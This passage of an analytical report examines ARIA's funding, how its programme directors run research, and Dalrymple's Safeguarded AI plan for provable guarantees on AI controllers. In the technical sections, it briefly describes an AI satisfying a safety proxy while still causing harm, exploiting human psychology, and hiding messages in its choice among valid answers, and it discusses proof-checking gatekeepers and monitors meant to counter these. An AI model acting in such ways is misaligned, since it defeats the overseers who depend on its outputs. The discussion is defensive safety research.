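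This arrangement keeps officials out of research decisions but leaves ARIA with little cash of its own. At the end of March 2026 it had £13.1m in the bank, about one month's spending at that year's rate, and owed £35.5m. If the department stopped funding it, within weeks ARIA would struggle to pay its bills.

### Where the Treasury could step in

Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former minister, doubted that ARIA could get its money with so few questions asked. He suggested that civil servants might be "wincing" at an agency that could become one big write-off. In his experience, mid-ranking officials often intervene when a public body asks its department for the next instalment. He gave the example of the Metropolitan Police, which has to request its money from the Home Office and faces some supervision when it does.

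Clifford replied that ARIA makes its case once and faces no separate scrutiny when it asks for cash. When Gur and Clifford described the monthly or quarterly contact as a conversation between two finance teams, Malthouse pointed out that the Treasury stood behind the department's team. The Treasury might not have used its power so far, he said, but one day it could decide it was "having difficulty with this". Clifford said that had not happened. He credited long negotiations with the Treasury when ARIA was set up, and civil servants who had respected the spirit of the Act as well as its wording.

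Malthouse then asked whether anyone at DSIT had asked ARIA to find savings in 2024, when the Treasury was looking for spare money in every department. Clifford said no, and Gur said not that he was aware of.

Their answer is useful but does not prove much. ARIA's target for 2024–25 was £27.6m, so even a 10% cut would have saved less than £3m. The Treasury could have saved more the following year, when the limit was £183.9m, but ARIA left £31.7m of that unused without the Treasury needing to ask. The Treasury has not yet had to choose between a large saving and a programme that ARIA badly wanted to fund.

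Malthouse was right about the weak point. The call-off system works as Clifford described only while the Treasury and the department choose not to use the monthly request as a checkpoint. The single business case was also tied to the original funding settlement, which ended in March 2026. A replacement that required separate approval for, say, every programme above £50m would give officials a say over Safeguarded AI without cutting ARIA's budget.

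### Why Labour kept paying

The Act is the most obvious explanation for ARIA's survival. Labour could not have abolished ARIA quickly without passing another Act, and it had more urgent uses for Parliament's time. But the Act does not explain why the budget grew, because Labour could have cut it without changing the law. Clifford credited the Act's tolerance of failure with the narrower benefit of helping ARIA in its dealings with the National Audit Office. A failed project is therefore a weaker excuse for cutting the budget.

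He also told MPs that cross-party support for the Act had helped persuade officials that ARIA should be different. This is plausible, since Labour's main objection had been about freedom of information. But Labour gave up nothing by supporting a new agency in 2021, and such support can fade when the same money could pay for something voters notice.

ARIA's small size probably mattered more. Its limit for 2025–26 was about 0.9% of the roughly £20bn that the government planned to spend on research that year, and its share in 2024–25 was far smaller. In March 2026 Vallance said that research money "was not interesting to people" when it sat in nine smallish pots, but that UKRI's single large pot was. ARIA's budget is still smallish, but this protection weakens as it grows, and its spending rose fivefold between 2024–25 and 2025–26.

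Labour's main budget rule also favoured research. It required taxes to cover day-to-day spending but allowed borrowing for investment. ARIA's funding counts as investment, so cutting it would not have helped the Chancellor meet the rule.

The most likely reason Labour offered ARIA more is that ministers wanted economic growth and believed science would produce it. Kyle told peers that the Treasury had looked for growth when it set research budgets, and that his department had won its case on those grounds. ARIA made the same argument in its 2024–25 report, saying that it supported the government's mission to fuel economic growth and citing eight new start-ups and seven British subsidiaries of foreign firms. Vallance gave peers the same figures.

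The evidence suggests that ARIA described existing plans in the new government's language rather than adapting its work to please it, at least in its interest in start-ups. In its report on the period to March 2024, before the election, ARIA already planned to use entrepreneurship to get research out of the laboratory. But ARIA does face pressure for quick results. Clifford told peers in November 2024 that looking for quick wins to maintain support was one of the agency's biggest risks. Research on mathematical guarantees for AI is much less likely than a new medical device to produce a start-up within two years.

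ARIA was also lucky that the new science minister, Vallance, believed in its freedoms. He had sat on its board until 16 July 2024, when he resigned to take the post. Clifford was writing the new government's plan for AI. It is hard to separate the effect of these connections from that of the growth argument, because Vallance was one of the people making it. ARIA got through the change of party, but this was an unusually gentle test because it did not face a science minister who wanted its money for something else.

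### What a multi-year settlement is worth

A Spending Review settlement is a plan that the Treasury announces. It helps ARIA sign multi-year agreements, and breaking it harms ministers politically, but it does not give ARIA a legal right to the money. Parliament still approves spending each year, ministers decide how much grant to pay within the limit, and a later government can announce a new plan. ARIA could not successfully sue for the 2029–30 budget that the Chancellor announced in 2025.

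Parts of a research budget can be at risk even when the total is growing. In the March 2026 hearing, Vallance said research had received its biggest ever settlement in a very tight review. Yet peers had received many letters from worried scientists. The research council for particle physics and astronomy had sent a letter asking what large cuts would mean, and several other councils had paused grants. Vallance said no one had decided on such cuts, and blamed the high cost of big scientific facilities.

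ARIA's research agreements let it end future payments with 60 days' notice. Programme directors can therefore stop a failing project quickly, but the clause would also make a cut to ARIA's grant easy for ministers to carry out, because the agency would not be left with years of unavoidable bills. If ARIA ran short of money, a university with a four-year ARIA project on AI safety could count on only about two months of further funding.

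The settlement still has real effects as long as people believe it will last. Gur told MPs that a clear view of future funding was one reason why 2025 was a good time to hand over to a new chief executive. ARIA had also attracted 330 applicants for that job, several of whom had led similar American agencies. Such people are unlikely to move to a body that expects to close in a year.

### The budget since July 2026

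ARIA's grant for 2026–27 was already in place when Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Kathleen Fisher had confirmed it in the accounts she signed 12 days earlier, and the auditor saw no serious doubt about ARIA's ability to continue for at least another year. The move to a new sponsor department does not in itself cancel the 2025 settlement, since funding normally transfers with the work it pays for. Burnham's ministers could still cut the grant during the year, but 2027–28 is the first full year for which they can easily set a different figure. The next Spending Review is due in 2027 on the timetable they inherited.

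At the end of June 2026, before the change of prime minister, ARIA was planning as if its funding would continue. It expected to hold competitions later that year for two sets of three-year brain-technology contracts, worth £8.3m and £1.3m (ARIA, 2026). If the contracts start in December 2026 as planned, they will finish three months before the 2025 settlement runs out. Three-year contracts that begin in the second half of 2027 will depend on money that no government has yet promised.

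## How programme directors choose, fund and stop research

Governments decide how much money ARIA gets, but ARIA's programme directors make most of the decisions about which research it funds. By November 2025, ARIA had recruited 16 programme directors.

### From open call to approved programme

ARIA recruits directors in groups, through open competition. The first eight joined in 2023, the second group arrived in April 2025, and a third will start in May 2027. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

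Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 that, besides technical skill, he wanted programme directors who thought independently and could adapt. About three-quarters of the first group came mainly from academia, so ARIA looked for more people from industry and start-ups for the second. It also told the new directors to develop at least one idea besides the one they had arrived with. Some directors work outside their original field. Jacques Carolan, for example, is a quantum physicist who runs a programme on brain technology.

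A new director first defines an "opportunity space", a research area that ARIA considers important, neglected and ready for a breakthrough. The director publishes a description of it, invites criticism and talks to researchers. Angie Burnett, who runs ARIA's programme on synthetic plant biology, held a workshop for about 65 people. The director then proposes a specific programme within the area, publishes a programme thesis explaining what it will attempt and why, and invites more comments.

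Before ARIA commits any money, the programme has to pass four tests, which Gur described to the Lords Science and Technology Committee in 2024:

- If the programme met its goal, could the result be transformative?
- Does it differ from what other funders already support?
- Is the goal clear enough for researchers to know what ARIA wants?
- Has the director dealt responsibly with regulation, governance and ethics?

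Under ARIA's *Ethics and Social Responsibility Policy* (2024), the agency's leaders and outside evaluators also consider the director's assessment of the social benefits and risks. The chief executive then decides. A board committee advises on ethics but cannot stop a programme. When Allison Gardner, a West Midlands MP, questioned this arrangement, Gur replied that a committee that could stop programmes would have to be conservative and settle for the lowest common denominator.

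Outsiders can't easily judge how tough ARIA's internal challenge to proposed programmes is. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, had worried that eight directors might produce only four programmes, but each of them produced one. In 2025–26 ARIA aimed to invite proposals for seven new programmes and did so for eight. These results could mean that the directors were good or that the challenge was weak, and a target for new programmes gives staff a reason to approve them. ARIA seems concerned too. Its latest annual report lists "programme selection and challenge" as a new strategic risk, and ARIA has revised its minimum standards for approval.

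### When reviewers disagree

With a programme approved, the director invites proposals from research teams. Outside experts review them, but the director decides which to recommend and the chief executive approves the major awards. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten:

| Proposal | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| B | 10, 10, 4, 3, 3 | 6 |

A panel that ranked proposals by average score would fund A. A programme director could fund B after reading the reasons behind its scores. If the three unimpressed reviewers thought the method was too new to trust, the director might accept that risk, but should probably listen if they had found a mistake in the mathematics. Real panels also discuss proposals, but several people who disliked B would still have to change their minds, whereas at ARIA only two people have to be convinced.

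Gur told MPs about a director who had overruled a reviewer. The reviewer could not see how ARIA could turn down an applicant who was the best in the field. The director preferred a proposal from a post-doc, an early-career researcher, because the idea was closer to what the programme needed.

American agencies work in a similar way. Pierre Azoulay, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Public Bill Committee that their programme managers had far more discretion over projects than staff at traditional funders such as the US National Science Foundation or, he supposed, UKRI (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)*, 2021).

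In his farewell note of January 2026, *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur called scepticism from at least some experts a necessary signal that a programme might overturn accepted thinking. However, experts are sceptical of bad ideas too. An unusual proposal on AI safety has a better chance under ARIA's method than it would with a panel, but so does a poor proposal that the director likes.

### Reviewing and closing projects

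Once research begins, directors meet each team every quarter. They ask whether the project still helps the programme and whether the team is working intensely enough, then grade the project red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar directs a programme that aims to cut the cost and energy use of AI hardware to a thousandth of today's level. Within six months he decided that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them.

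Baroness Brown, who chaired the Lords hearing, asked what would happen if a project on that programme could achieve only a hundredfold improvement. Gur said Bramhavar had chosen the thousandfold target after talking to AI companies, because a gain that large would make the industry rethink its investments. If a smaller gain would not do that, ARIA would probably end or redirect the project.

Directors can also expand work that is going well. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50m for the Scaling Inference Lab, which builds on Bramhavar's programme by giving start-ups a place to test new AI hardware.

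Two closures by September 2025 is a small number for an agency that already had more than a hundred projects that spring, according to its *Reporting and policies*. Most of the projects were new, and Clifford told MPs it was too early for many decisions about which to drop. But ARIA has also added "portfolio management too passive" to its list of main risks and introduced annual reviews of whole programmes. If directors rarely stop anything, ARIA loses one of its main reasons for giving them so much freedom.

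### How the model could protect research from politics

Ministers do not decide on individual projects and cannot veto a proposal they dislike. ARIA's board cannot veto one either, as it deals with finances, processes and the overall level of risk. To block a proposal, a minister would have to persuade the programme director or the chief executive, neither of whom ministers appoint. But the chief executive approves every programme, so a minister who wanted different research would need to persuade only one person.

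Regional funding offers a small example of political pressure on this system. In September 2025, Gardner pointed out that the West Midlands received 0.8% of ARIA's funding. Gur said ARIA should look into it and encouraged local institutions to get in touch. The region received 1.0% of the research funding ARIA awarded in 2025–26, so the complaint had little visible effect, although five months of the financial year had passed when Gardner made it. ARIA sets geographical targets for the discovery stage, when directors are still developing their ideas, but it met them in only three of that year's eight new programmes.

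Committing money early may also help protect projects from political interference. ARIA had committed £475m by December 2025, after less than two years of funding research. A minister would find it harder to end a project quietly once it is under way, because the researchers who lose work can complain publicly. This protection is mainly political, because ARIA can end its payments with 60 days' notice.

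Fixed terms also mean that directors do not change when the government does. The first directors had been in post for less than a year when Labour won the 2024 election, and none had left by September 2025. If the third group serve three years from May 2027, they will still be in post after the next general election, which is due by August 2029, and a new government could not replace them.

Such freedom can attract political pressure. Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, interviewed George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister who had backed ARIA. Freeman said the agency should account to the minister and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance, though he did not want ministers to control it. Gur had told MPs that if he and his 16 directors sat round a table, one of them could explain any funding decision. That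 will be harder in a larger agency, and Grove reports that the autumn 2025 Budget gave ARIA £1.2bn over four years, with its annual budget due to reach £400m by 2030.

### What happens when directors and funding move on

Staff turnover also makes the research less secure, because each programme begins as one person's idea. Nicole Wheeler was developing a programme on tools to help institutions and communities make complex decisions together, but ARIA paused work on it when she went on extended leave.

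A new programme director may also think differently from the last one. ARIA cancelled the original machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI in 2025, and David Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann in 2026. ARIA accepts this kind of disruption because it does not believe that progress comes from keeping the same leader. But turnover makes political influence harder to detect, because a change that a new director makes for scientific reasons can look just like one that a minister asked for.

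Funding also ends by design. Gardner told Gur and Clifford that researchers trying something completely new might spend three years just getting their equipment to work, and then have to look for more money when they should be doing research. Gur agreed that this was a tension. He said programmes would normally last three to five years because the ideas behind them would go out of date, and that a successful one might lead to a second or third. This has begun to happen with Carolan, who is now leading a second brain-technology programme.

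Clifford did not want researchers to depend on a single funder. He said that ARIA had failed if nobody else would take over a programme after three or five years. As an investor, he had learned that if he was still a project's next funder after that long, something was usually wrong. Gardner was not reassured, because to her ARIA sounded no different from the short-term funding that scientists had always suffered from.

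Clifford's test suits technologies that someone will want to buy. A more efficient AI chip can attract investors before it is finished. A method for proving that AI systems are safe might work and still find no customers, if it is expensive and nobody requires companies to use it. That would be a failure under Clifford's test, even though the lack of a market is a common reason for public funding. To continue, the research would need a second ARIA programme, with a new approval, possibly a new director, and money from a later Spending Review, so a government could let it end without cancelling anything.

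### Evidence from the American agencies

The case for giving one person so much discretion rests largely on DARPA and the agencies that copied it. ARIA's favourite example is HACMS, a DARPA programme created by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. HACMS used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software, to protect an unmanned helicopter. Experts had called the programme impossible, but in a 2014 test, expert hackers tried to take control of the helicopter in flight and failed. This is weak evidence of how often programme directors are right, because ARIA chose the example after it had succeeded.

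ARPA-E, the US government's equivalent agency for energy research, attracted $1.8bn in private funding between 2009 and 2016, according to Grove. Steven Chu, who set it up as US energy secretary, told Grove that private money often arrived within months of the agency's own. He said managers reviewed projects every quarter and ruthlessly ended those unlikely to work, though a team that had tried something daring could apply again without penalty.

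The $1.8bn shows that investors liked these projects, but they might have backed many of them without ARPA-E's support. A better test would compare them with similar projects that ARPA-E narrowly rejected. Such comparisons are difficult at DARPA too. Grove quotes a 2019 study by MIT economists, who found DARPA "very resistant to systematic evaluation". Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, complained to Grove that Britain had set up ARIA without even attempting a cost-benefit model.

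The American results may not transfer to Britain. Azoulay told MPs that a shared mission helps projects at DARPA and ARPA-E achieve more together than they would separately, but that he could not find a mission in the ARIA Bill.

None of this evidence shows that programme directors protect an agency from politicians. Private investment and secure helicopters are results of research, and an agency can produce them whether or not ministers interfere. ARPA-E survived President Trump's 2017 attempt to end its funding, but Chu credited bipartisan support in Congress, which the agency had worked to build. An agency that used ordinary peer review might have survived in the same way.

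### Rules for directors who leave

Programme directors give public money to organisations that may later want to hire them. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) requires everyone who works with the agency to declare interests that could affect their judgement, including conflicts that seem likely to arise. ARIA can then ask them to withdraw from a decision or have a colleague check it. The agency also publishes a register of directors' outside interests and updates it every quarter, but the register leaves out their personal shareholdings. The 2024 policy has no rule about the jobs people take after they leave ARIA.

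Kit Malthouse raised this gap at the September 2025 hearing, asking what would stop a director from joining an organisation they had given £10m. Gur said ARIA was still working on a policy that would require directors to tell the agency as soon as they began talking to a possible employer, and to withdraw from decisions about that employer. He planned to have the policy ready for the next board meeting, about four weeks later, but did not know whether the board would approve it then.

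Gur did not expect any of the first directors to leave for at least 18 months, though he accepted that someone might. Dalrymple handed over Safeguarded AI less than eight months later. ARIA therefore needed the rule earlier than Gur had expected, though the handover is not evidence that Dalrymple had a conflict. It is still unclear whether the board adopted the rule. The July 2026 annual report describes conflict rules only for board members.

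The rule Gur outlined would cover decisions made during job talks, but it would do little about a director who favoured a company for two years before discussing a job there. A compulsory waiting period would be stronger, but it might put off the people from industry whom ARIA wants to recruit. Azoulay thought fixed terms were a safeguard, because managers who know they will return to a university or a company want to protect their reputations. He described this as an addition to formal rules, and ARIA had not finished writing its own.

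A scandal over a single job could give ministers a reason to demand the project-by-project approval that ARIA's founders wanted to avoid. MPs are already watching for conflicts of interest at the agency. Times Higher Education reported that Clifford resigned as chair in September 2026 after one of them raised concerns about his new role at the AI company Anthropic.

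## The original Safeguarded AI plan: mathematical guarantees for AI systems

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", was one of ARIA's first programme directors. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable.

Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed that powerful AI should control important systems only if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. This is a proved upper bound on the probability that a system violates its safety specification, given a world model. The safety specification states precisely what must not happen, and the world model is an explicit mathematical description of the AI's environment.

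Dalrymple wanted to show by the end of the programme that AI could outperform existing methods, and be more robust, in at least one narrow field, such as running an electricity grid or a supply chain. He wanted a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

### Why Dalrymple did not rely on testing

AI companies mostly check their models by estimating how often the models give unsafe answers to a fixed set of questions, or by asking skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can (red-teaming). Dalrymple thought both methods were useful for finding faults but poor at showing that none remain. Users will phrase requests in ways no tester tried and build models into larger programs that nobody tested.

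Rare failures are also hard to assess by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one day in a million, engineers would need about three million days of independent tests without a failure, which is more than 8,000 years. They could run the tests faster in a simulator, but then the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

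### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple called his design a gatekeeper, because it stands between a powerful AI system and the world. It has five steps:

1. Experts in the field write the world model with help from AI, and people audit every change to it.
2. The people whom the system will affect discuss how much risk is acceptable, and experts turn the answer into a safety specification.
3. An AI system proposes a controller, the program that will make the decisions. It also produces a proof certificate, which is a detailed argument that the controller meets the specification.
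4. A small, separate program checks the certificate. If there is a gap in the proof, the AI has to try again.
5. The controller goes into service alongside a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model. If the two diverge, a simpler and more cautious backup controller takes over.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

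One type of certificate Dalrymple hoped to use is the barrier certificate. For the probabilistic version, the AI finds a formula that gives every possible state of the system a danger score of zero or more. Every unsafe state must score at least 1, and under the controller, the expected score at the next moment must never be higher than the current score. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the starting score. If the system starts with a score of 0.000001, that probability is at most one in a million. The checker has to confirm that the formula meets these conditions, but it does not matter how the AI found it.

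An early version of the thesis includes a sample safety specification. Dalrymple imagined running the world model twice with the same random events, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The probability that someone comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must be below one in 10,000.

### The framework behind the plan

Other researchers had the same broad idea as Dalrymple. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Four of the 17, including Dalrymple, Bengio and Russell, said Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park had shown them how similar their research agendas were.

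"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defined a family of methods with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces the guarantee. The paper ranked the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

World models range from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a simulator that a machine has learned from data and whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of cause and effect. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation.

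Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At level 8, researchers can stop after a limited time and know how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. At level 9, they have a true upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

When Dalrymple revised his thesis in 2024, however, he set the programme's target at levels 7 to 9. A level 7 method would reach the right answer if it ran forever, but nobody can say how wrong it might be when it stops. He also changed the thesis's subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". Dalrymple had therefore loosened the programme's idea of a guarantee before ARIA had spent most of the money.

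The framework also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can estimate from records how often a power station will break down, but they may have no good basis for putting a probability on a new kind of cyberattack. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In such cases the world model lists the possibilities without probabilities, and the proof must hold for every one.

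### An illustrative example: balancing an electricity grid

British mains electricity alternates at about 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and a large fall can cause blackouts. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to decide, second by second, how much power its batteries and gas plants should provide. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

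The safety specification requires at most a one-in-a-million chance that the frequency will leave the range 49.5 to 50.5 hertz during the next 24 hours.

The world model includes this equation:

*Fall in frequency per second = 50 × power shortfall ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning machinery)*

If the grid's machinery stores 120,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and a 1,200-megawatt power station suddenly fails, the frequency starts to fall by 0.25 hertz per second. If it started at 50 hertz and nothing responded, it would leave the safe range after two seconds. The model must also include the failure rates of power stations, the response times of batteries and the range within which demand could vary.

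An AI system finds a controller with a certificate for the one-in-a-million bound, and the checker accepts it. The operator also has a backup controller, which keeps more power in reserve and cuts off large industrial customers who have agreed to this in advance. The backup costs more to run but handles a wider range of problems.

The operator still cannot conclude that the risk of failure is one in a million, because the proof depends on the world model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Perhaps thousands of home solar systems switch themselves off at a frequency that the modellers did not expect. By the union bound, a basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of two things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

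*P(failure) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(failure while the model is right)*

*P(failure) ≤ 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001, or about 1%*

The overall bound is about 10,000 times weaker than the one the AI proved. A better proof would hardly help, since even a proved bound of one in a billion would leave the overall bound at about 1%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve the overall bound.

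The 1% is an upper bound, because the grid might get through the day even with a faulty model. If the monitor and backup controller caught nine out of ten modelling errors in time, the bound would fall to about 0.1%. But someone would have to estimate both the 1% and the nine out of ten from past records, tests and engineering judgement. The method reduces reliance on such evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

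The guarantee weakens over longer periods. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a controller that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is 1% per hour, the guaranteed probability of safety over a day is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. They suggested approving controllers for limited periods, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

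### Three technical areas and £59m

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs) and wanted each to disprove a common reason for dismissing the idea.

| Technical area | Claim to disprove | Planned funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TA1: tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Theory: up to £3.5m in the first year, for 10–16 awards. Software and user interfaces: £14.2m for 3–6 teams. Social and legal research: £3.4m for 2–6 teams, then £1m |
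| Original TA2: machine learning | Provably safe AI could not compete economically | £1m for up to five teams to write proposals, then £18m for one organisation |
| TA3: applications | Nobody would use it even if it worked | £5.4m for about ten teams in the first phase |

These sums come to £46.5m, which left £12.5m of the £59m for later phases and other costs.

In TA1, mathematicians had to design a common language for world models. Engineers describe power grids with differential equations, while other specialists use models based on random processes. Dalrymple wanted to combine such models, so that a model of an epidemic could show how a lockdown would change demand for electricity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises research funding, the software teams would then turn the theory into working tools, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. ARIA also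 chose six teams to study questions such as how to combine people's conflicting views about safety.

ARIA wanted the TA1 tools to be open source by default, but it planned to keep most of the original TA2 secret. Dalrymple thought success in TA2 would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* described a single British organisation with world-class cybersecurity, which would keep most of its inventions as trade secrets. A diverse board would decide what to publish or release. ARIA was in effect offering to start a small AI laboratory, whose board would have been further removed from ministers than ARIA itself. ARIA cancelled this part of the programme in 2025.

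TA3 brought in people who knew particular industries. Dalrymple looked for fields that scientists already understood in principle, where better control could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Electricity grids meet those conditions well. His list of possible fields also included infectious disease, which depends much more on how people behave. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports nine TA3 teams, two led by Oxford researchers.

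In August 2024 Bengio, winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, became the programme's Scientific Director. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he would advise on the whole programme but concentrate on TA2 and TA3. He was also working on his own method for guaranteeing that an AI system would not take harmful actions. Few scientists could have given the programme as much credibility, but he had already co-written the paper that made the case for the approach, so ARIA could not count on him as an independent sceptic.

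### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Early in 2025 Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the most substantive critiques to be Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software.

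Dickson's main objection was that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing software. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Guarantees about living things are harder still. Dickson thought that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life.

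Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, showing that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees does not require predicting the exact temperature. She argued that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people just by checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. She accepted that this was beyond current science, and that such a strict test would also block some useful gene therapies.

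Her answer works well for many engineered systems but is less convincing for biology, because a DNA sequence could do harm in other ways, for instance by carrying the instructions for a toxin. A world model can also be too cautious. If the grid operator's model allowed every power station to fail at the same moment, no controller could pass.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly. Ammann answered that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can check them.

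Dalrymple and colleagues argued that good enough models must be possible, because an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan. But a safety proof has to cover every way the system could do harm, while an attacker has to find only one plan that works.

To account for human behaviour, the authors proposed listing everything people might do and proving the system safe in each case. This could work for a grid, where the choices of millions of households average out. Ammann accepted that the method is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

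### Defining harm

Harm has no clear boundary, unlike a grid's frequency, which either stays within its limits or does not. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Engineers could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a powerful AI system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still hurting people.

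Dalrymple's sample specification shows how easily a definition can go wrong. It counts only people who are harmed with the AI in control but would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. On an electricity grid, doing nothing would soon cause a blackout. The specification would not count harm to anyone the blackout would have hurt, so a dangerous controller could meet it. The operator would need to compare the AI with the existing control system instead.

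Ammann replied that most applications do not need a general definition of harm. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must avoid. They can also set an easier test: the main controller must never take the system beyond the point where the backup could return it to safety. The proof then has to cover only a few steps ahead.

She conceded that the method is not promising for chatbots, which are among the most widely used AI products, because natural language is too open-ended. In a reply, one critic asked how anyone could write a specification that stopped an AI from exploiting human psychology, which she had included among the dangers the approach should address. The only answer in her essay is to keep such an AI away from people and let it communicate through narrow, checkable outputs.

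### Proofs about large neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that nobody can usefully verify a large neural network. Even a small modern model has billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and formal tools cannot handle anything close to that size. Verifiers sometimes simplify the problem by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he considered the resulting proofs irrelevant to the real system.

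Ammann largely agreed, and said that the plan did not depend on verifying large models. The large model proposes an answer, and the checker examines only the proof that comes with it. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, similarly commented on her essay that the AI can do any calculations as long as the gatekeeper checks the proof before the answer can affect anything.

This answers most but not all of the objection. In some versions of Dalrymple's plan, engineers simplify and retrain a frontier model (one of the most capable available) so that they can verify it, then use it as the controller itself. The controller would have to be far smaller than the original model. The alternative is to check each decision just before the system acts on it, which avoids proving anything about the whole network but requires a very fast verifier.

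Even a valid answer could carry a hidden message. A grid has many safe schedules, for example, and an AI could encode information in which one it chooses. Ammann suggested requiring a proof that the answer is the only possible one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Where there are many good answers, engineers could limit the AI's choice among them.

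AI has become much better at finding proofs. Ammann reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and they have improved a lot since then. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would help as much with world models and specifications. Better proofs cannot make up for a bad world model, as the grid example shows.

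### Would anyone use it?

Dalrymple accepted that a safe system is no use if nobody chooses it over a less safe one. Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software, but doubted that such software could replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thought that AI restricted to being a tool would not stay that way, because users could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

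Dalrymple and colleagues replied that much of the cost comes at the start, and that checking another AI system should cost much less once people have written good specifications and built the tools. Their argument is more plausible for electricity companies, which already have to meet strict standards, than for companies that sell chatbots.

Another obstacle, Dickson pointed out, is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. A grid operator can inspect its own equipment, but governments would find it much harder to check each other's AI systems.

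Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would persuade rival AI developers and countries to use superhuman AI only inside systems with mathematical guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, they might agree to this if it took less than 15 years to make AI safe enough to release fully, and if the restricted systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These thresholds depend on his assumptions about what each side wants, and a single demonstration on an electricity grid would be weak evidence that they could be met.

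The most damaging criticism is probably the one Hatfield-Dodds made in a comment on Ammann's essay. He wrote that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but discuss the dangers of near-future general AI when they argue that guarantees matter. He called the approach "vaporware" and said that a working demonstration might change his mind. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters had not promised results so soon.

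Ammann's best answer to the charge of narrowness is that securing power grids and other vital systems would limit the damage any hostile AI could do. This benefit would justify funding the research even if it never made a chatbot safe. But Ammann is claiming much less than Dalrymple, who hoped that success in all three technical areas would show a workable path to safe transformative AI.

### Would it have happened without ARIA?

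ARIA looks for advances that are unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple argued that very little money had gone into quantitative guarantees for AI because most people thought them impossible, or too slow and not valuable enough compared with using the latest models directly.

Funders probably also had more ordinary reasons. The richest AI companies sell general-purpose assistants, which are poorly suited to the method. University grants often support one team at a time, but this plan needed mathematicians, programmers and grid engineers to agree on shared formats and build on one another's work.

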